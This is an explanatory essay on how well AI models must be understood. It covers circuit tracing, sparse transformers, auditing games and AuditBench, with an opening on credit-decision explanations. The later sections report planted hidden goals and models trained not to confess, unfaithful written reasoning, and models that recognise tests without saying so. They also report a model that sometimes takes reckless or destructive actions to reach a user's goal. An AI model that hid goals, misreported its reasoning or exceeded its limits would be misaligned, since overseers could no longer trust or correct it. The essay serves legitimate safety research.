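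The size of the test can matter more than the pass mark. Suppose a bank tests a model on 50 new officers and requires at least 45 of them to work out an applicant's score. If exactly 90% of all new officers could do it, the model would fail about 38% of the time because of who happened to be in the sample. Each officer changes the result by two percentage points, so there is no point in debating a one-point difference in the pass mark.

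A cut-off becomes a serious problem when a tiny difference in the score has drastic consequences. A bank that would have to abandon its model if one officer failed has a strong reason to choose easy cases for the test. The regulator can reduce this temptation by setting the cases in advance and making the consequences gradual, for example by requiring closer monitoring after a narrow failure. American discrimination law takes a similar approach to hiring. Under a rule of thumb Vredenburgh describes, hiring people from a protected group at below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is evidence of discrimination. The number 80 is not special, but an employer at 79% has a chance to justify its practice before anyone concludes that it broke the law.

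Sometimes the threshold isn't arbitrary. Suppose the applicant with a recent default, high debt and a low income gets a letter that mentions only the default. The letter contains half of what she needs to know, but it is less than half as useful as a complete one, because clearing the default alone won't get her the loan.

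## What would count as understanding a large language model well enough?

If a lender's model uses three facts and has two possible outputs, the lender can tell a refused applicant everything she needs to know. A large language model takes in text of any length and produces more text, so someone has to decide what counts as a fact before anyone can ask which facts guaranteed an answer or how much each one contributed.

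*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script defines a function, randomNum, with two inputs called max and min. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the inputs a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

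This is a good counterfactual explanation, but no list of the model's inputs contained "misleading variable names", so the investigator had to think of it. Somebody also had to describe the mistake in a way that a program could count, because Gemma's answers vary and the experiment measured how often the mistake occurred. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They leave out cases in between.

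People also ask different questions about language models. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, while a company about to release a language model wants to know whether it has a harmful tendency, such as deceiving users, that might appear only in rare situations. Even a completely faithful explanation of one answer can't settle that question.

### Features and circuits

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out the internal computations of a trained network. Since most neurons serve several functions at once, researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that represent something, such as the state of Texas. A *circuit* is a group of features or neurons and the connections through which they produce a result. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million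 features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They first trained a stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For this prompt, a program worked out which features were active and how strongly each affected the others, and dropped those that hardly affected the answer. The researchers labelled and grouped the rest by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped these steps also contributed.

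The stand-in might work differently from Claude, so they tested the account on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This test resembles the swapping test for small networks described earlier. It also shows what a circuit can add to an attribution. A method that only scores the words of the prompt could not have found "Texas", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

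How much of the model's behaviour this method accounts for depends on the measure. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the stand-in's output match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. Dropping minor features typically makes the diagram ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%. The smaller diagram often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The method also takes as given which earlier words the network draws information from, and doesn't explain why it uses those words.

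Lindsey and colleagues say that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 20% loss is measured against the full diagram for one prompt, and the quarter depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what satisfied them, so none of these percentages measures how much of the model people understand.

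### A threshold on circuit size

OpenAI's sparse models, mentioned in the first section, come with a more exact measure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained these small language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark.

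For each task, a program looks for the smallest part of the network that can do it with a loss of 0.15. The program deletes a component by fixing its activity at its average over the training data. If the loss is in the usual units, 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The network's interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections left, and a lower score is better.

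On this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs 12 components and nine connections. One component detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which mark opened it. A later step copies this record to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

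The choice of 0.15 hardly affects the comparison, because the sparse circuits were about 16 times smaller at every loss the researchers tried. The model also did much worse on the task when the researchers deleted only the circuit, which shows that the model relies on it.

But 0.15 is a threshold for how well the circuit does the task. The method doesn't determine how small a circuit must be for a person to understand it, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To find out whether people could follow the circuits, they chose three that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day.

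One of these gives better evidence of understanding than the 16-fold figure. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The researchers found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to predict a mistake in new cases, which is close to what people had to do in the earlier tests.

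Each circuit covers only one narrow task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Understanding the whole model would require knowing what the other connections do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes some progress on this by testing weights one at a time. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

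The insurer in an earlier section could choose a readable model and lose almost no accuracy, but sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror part of an existing dense one, perhaps only for an important behaviour such as deception, but their experiments with this are preliminary.

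### Full understanding or a solved problem

Leo Gao wants researchers to keep aiming for full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he admits that nobody has a watertight definition of it, but thinks researchers can measure progress anyway, as they have with AI's abilities. One test is to replace a feature's real activity with the activity that a written explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another is to test an explanation of a whole circuit by changing everything that should not matter if the explanation is right, and checking performance again. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests.

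Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, for instance on a new kind of model.

A commenter on the essay replied that the goal is unattainable because AI systems contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. This is a strong objection to requiring certainty, but a much weaker one to Gao's practical proposal to keep raising the standard that explanations have to meet.

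Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a change from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems, with progress measured on "proxy tasks" that stand in for the real problem and have a checkable result. It also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and to invent new ones only when these fail. In a talk from the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda recommends combining several methods that each add some confidence.

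The pragmatic approach makes it much easier to say what is enough, because the task sets the threshold. Its weakness, like that of Krishnan's advice to pursue goals directly, is that somebody has to think of the task first. Gao's approach might reveal problems that nobody has thought of. But a company can't use it to decide whether this year's model is safe to release, because if every method scores zero on the strictest tests, no model would pass them.

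### Finding flaws that somebody planted

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a harmful tendency into a model, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can calculate a detection rate.

In one such game, three of four human teams found the hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, describes AI agents that play the same game. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the game to develop their agent. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

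Interpretability tools were important for winning that game because they helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. With a real flaw, there may be no such data to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder version of the game, in which auditors had no access to the data that planted the flaw. The paper's tool uses two copies of a language model. One turns the target's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction. Auditors with this tool found the hidden motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other tools.

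In the broadest test so far, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

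| What the agent could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings that the model's replies must start with | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. Tools that did raised the average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. Adjusting the model towards honesty was harmful because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. The average detection rate across all the tools was only 22.2% on the hardest type of model.

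These rates are generous in one respect, because the agent could make ten guesses and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of the ten to believe.

They may be too harsh in another respect, because an agent can't find a flaw that the model hardly has. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original did. They also released smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 of these. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. A new detection method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, then worked on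 all seven. This is encouraging, but success on seven models with obvious flaws is weak evidence that the method would find subtle ones.

It is also doubtful whether tools that find planted flaws will find natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, including Anthropic's new one, on behaviours that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about randomNum. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The researchers' explanation is that planting a flaw leaves traces that look out of place, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt that an auditor can already see. The tools generally picked up the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. Anthropic's tool stated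 the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

This experiment excluded tools that change the model's internal activity, because using one would be close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Questions that an experiment can answer don't require an interpretability tool, so this experiment's result is only indirect evidence about the harder questions for which people want these tools. Still, if a tool can't help with the easier questions, that is a bad sign.

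A detection rate can be turned into a threshold. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain hidden flaw, and an audit that never gives false alarms finds nothing:

| Chance that the audit finds the flaw if it is there | Remaining chance of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

To bring the risk down to 1%, the audit would need a detection rate of about 91%. That rate has to hold for the kind of flaw in question, which is hard to establish by testing the audit on planted flaws. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that their own method would be quite likely to miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce people's concern.

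### Asking the model

Language models can explain themselves in plain words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If these accounts were faithful, they would be by far the easiest way to learn the key factors. Claude's false claim that it carried the one shows that they can't be trusted without checking.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", to a multiple-choice question and then removing it. If the model's answer changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. This test is exact and easy to automate, but it covers only one kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only two points on more general questions.

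Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on a wide range of natural behaviours. After a conversation, the model had to say whether a certain edit to the prompt would have changed what it did. Two models became much better at this, including on questions with hints, which their training had not covered. They ended up about as good as Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversations.

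The researchers tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same data the first had learned from, and it did just as well as the first model did at predicting itself. Earlier studies disagree on this point, but here the self-explanations seem to have been good guesses that a well-informed observer could also make, rather than reports of what had happened inside the model.

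Training models to give reasons in their own words worked less well. The larger of the two models improved from 59% to 68% at saying whether a hint had caused its answer, and the smaller one did not improve. On natural behaviours, the explanations helped weak AI systems predict what the model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur. A regulator who tested such explanations only on weak AI systems would have approved them.

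Written reasoning has the same problem. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku had been given an answer to arrive at. Its written steps looked like a calculation leading to that answer, but the trace showed that the model had started from the answer and chosen an intermediate number to fit. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even from the full written reasoning.

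A model's written reasoning may also leave something out. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, Anthropic's tool found signs in 16% of cases that the model had recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was below 1% for real conversations. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But the tool can also be wrong, sometimes describing phrases that were not in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the tool's output and tries to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, because neither the model's own account nor the tool's description is enough by itself.

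### Company targets and release decisions

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI. The 2027 target is hard to measure because it doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". A tool that always found 60 of 100 known kinds of flaw but never the other 40 would detect most problems, yet a model in which it found no flaws could still have any of those 40.

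The results published by late 2026 fall well short of the target on any ordinary reading, since even Anthropic's new tool rarely revealed the planted motive. Companies may have better tools that they haven't described. Interpretability has already been useful, though. Anthropic used its new tool in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them, and the tool helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

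Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models, but Anthropic has given other reasons for its main release decisions in 2026. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic explains that it withheld the model from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities. It made wider release of such models depend on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. When it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This assessment measures behaviour, and a model could do well on it without anyone understanding why.

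In these documents, interpretability serves as supporting evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This affects how to fix the problem, because teaching the model that such actions are wrong may not help if it already represents them that way. But none of these statements sets how well a model must be understood before release.

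Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early for governments to require interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should make companies do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models, without setting a threshold. A company could already set its own threshold, such as requiring auditors to find nine in ten flaws planted by an independent team. The best tool in *AuditBench* would fall short, finding 58% overall and coming close only on the easiest type of model, at 86.6%.
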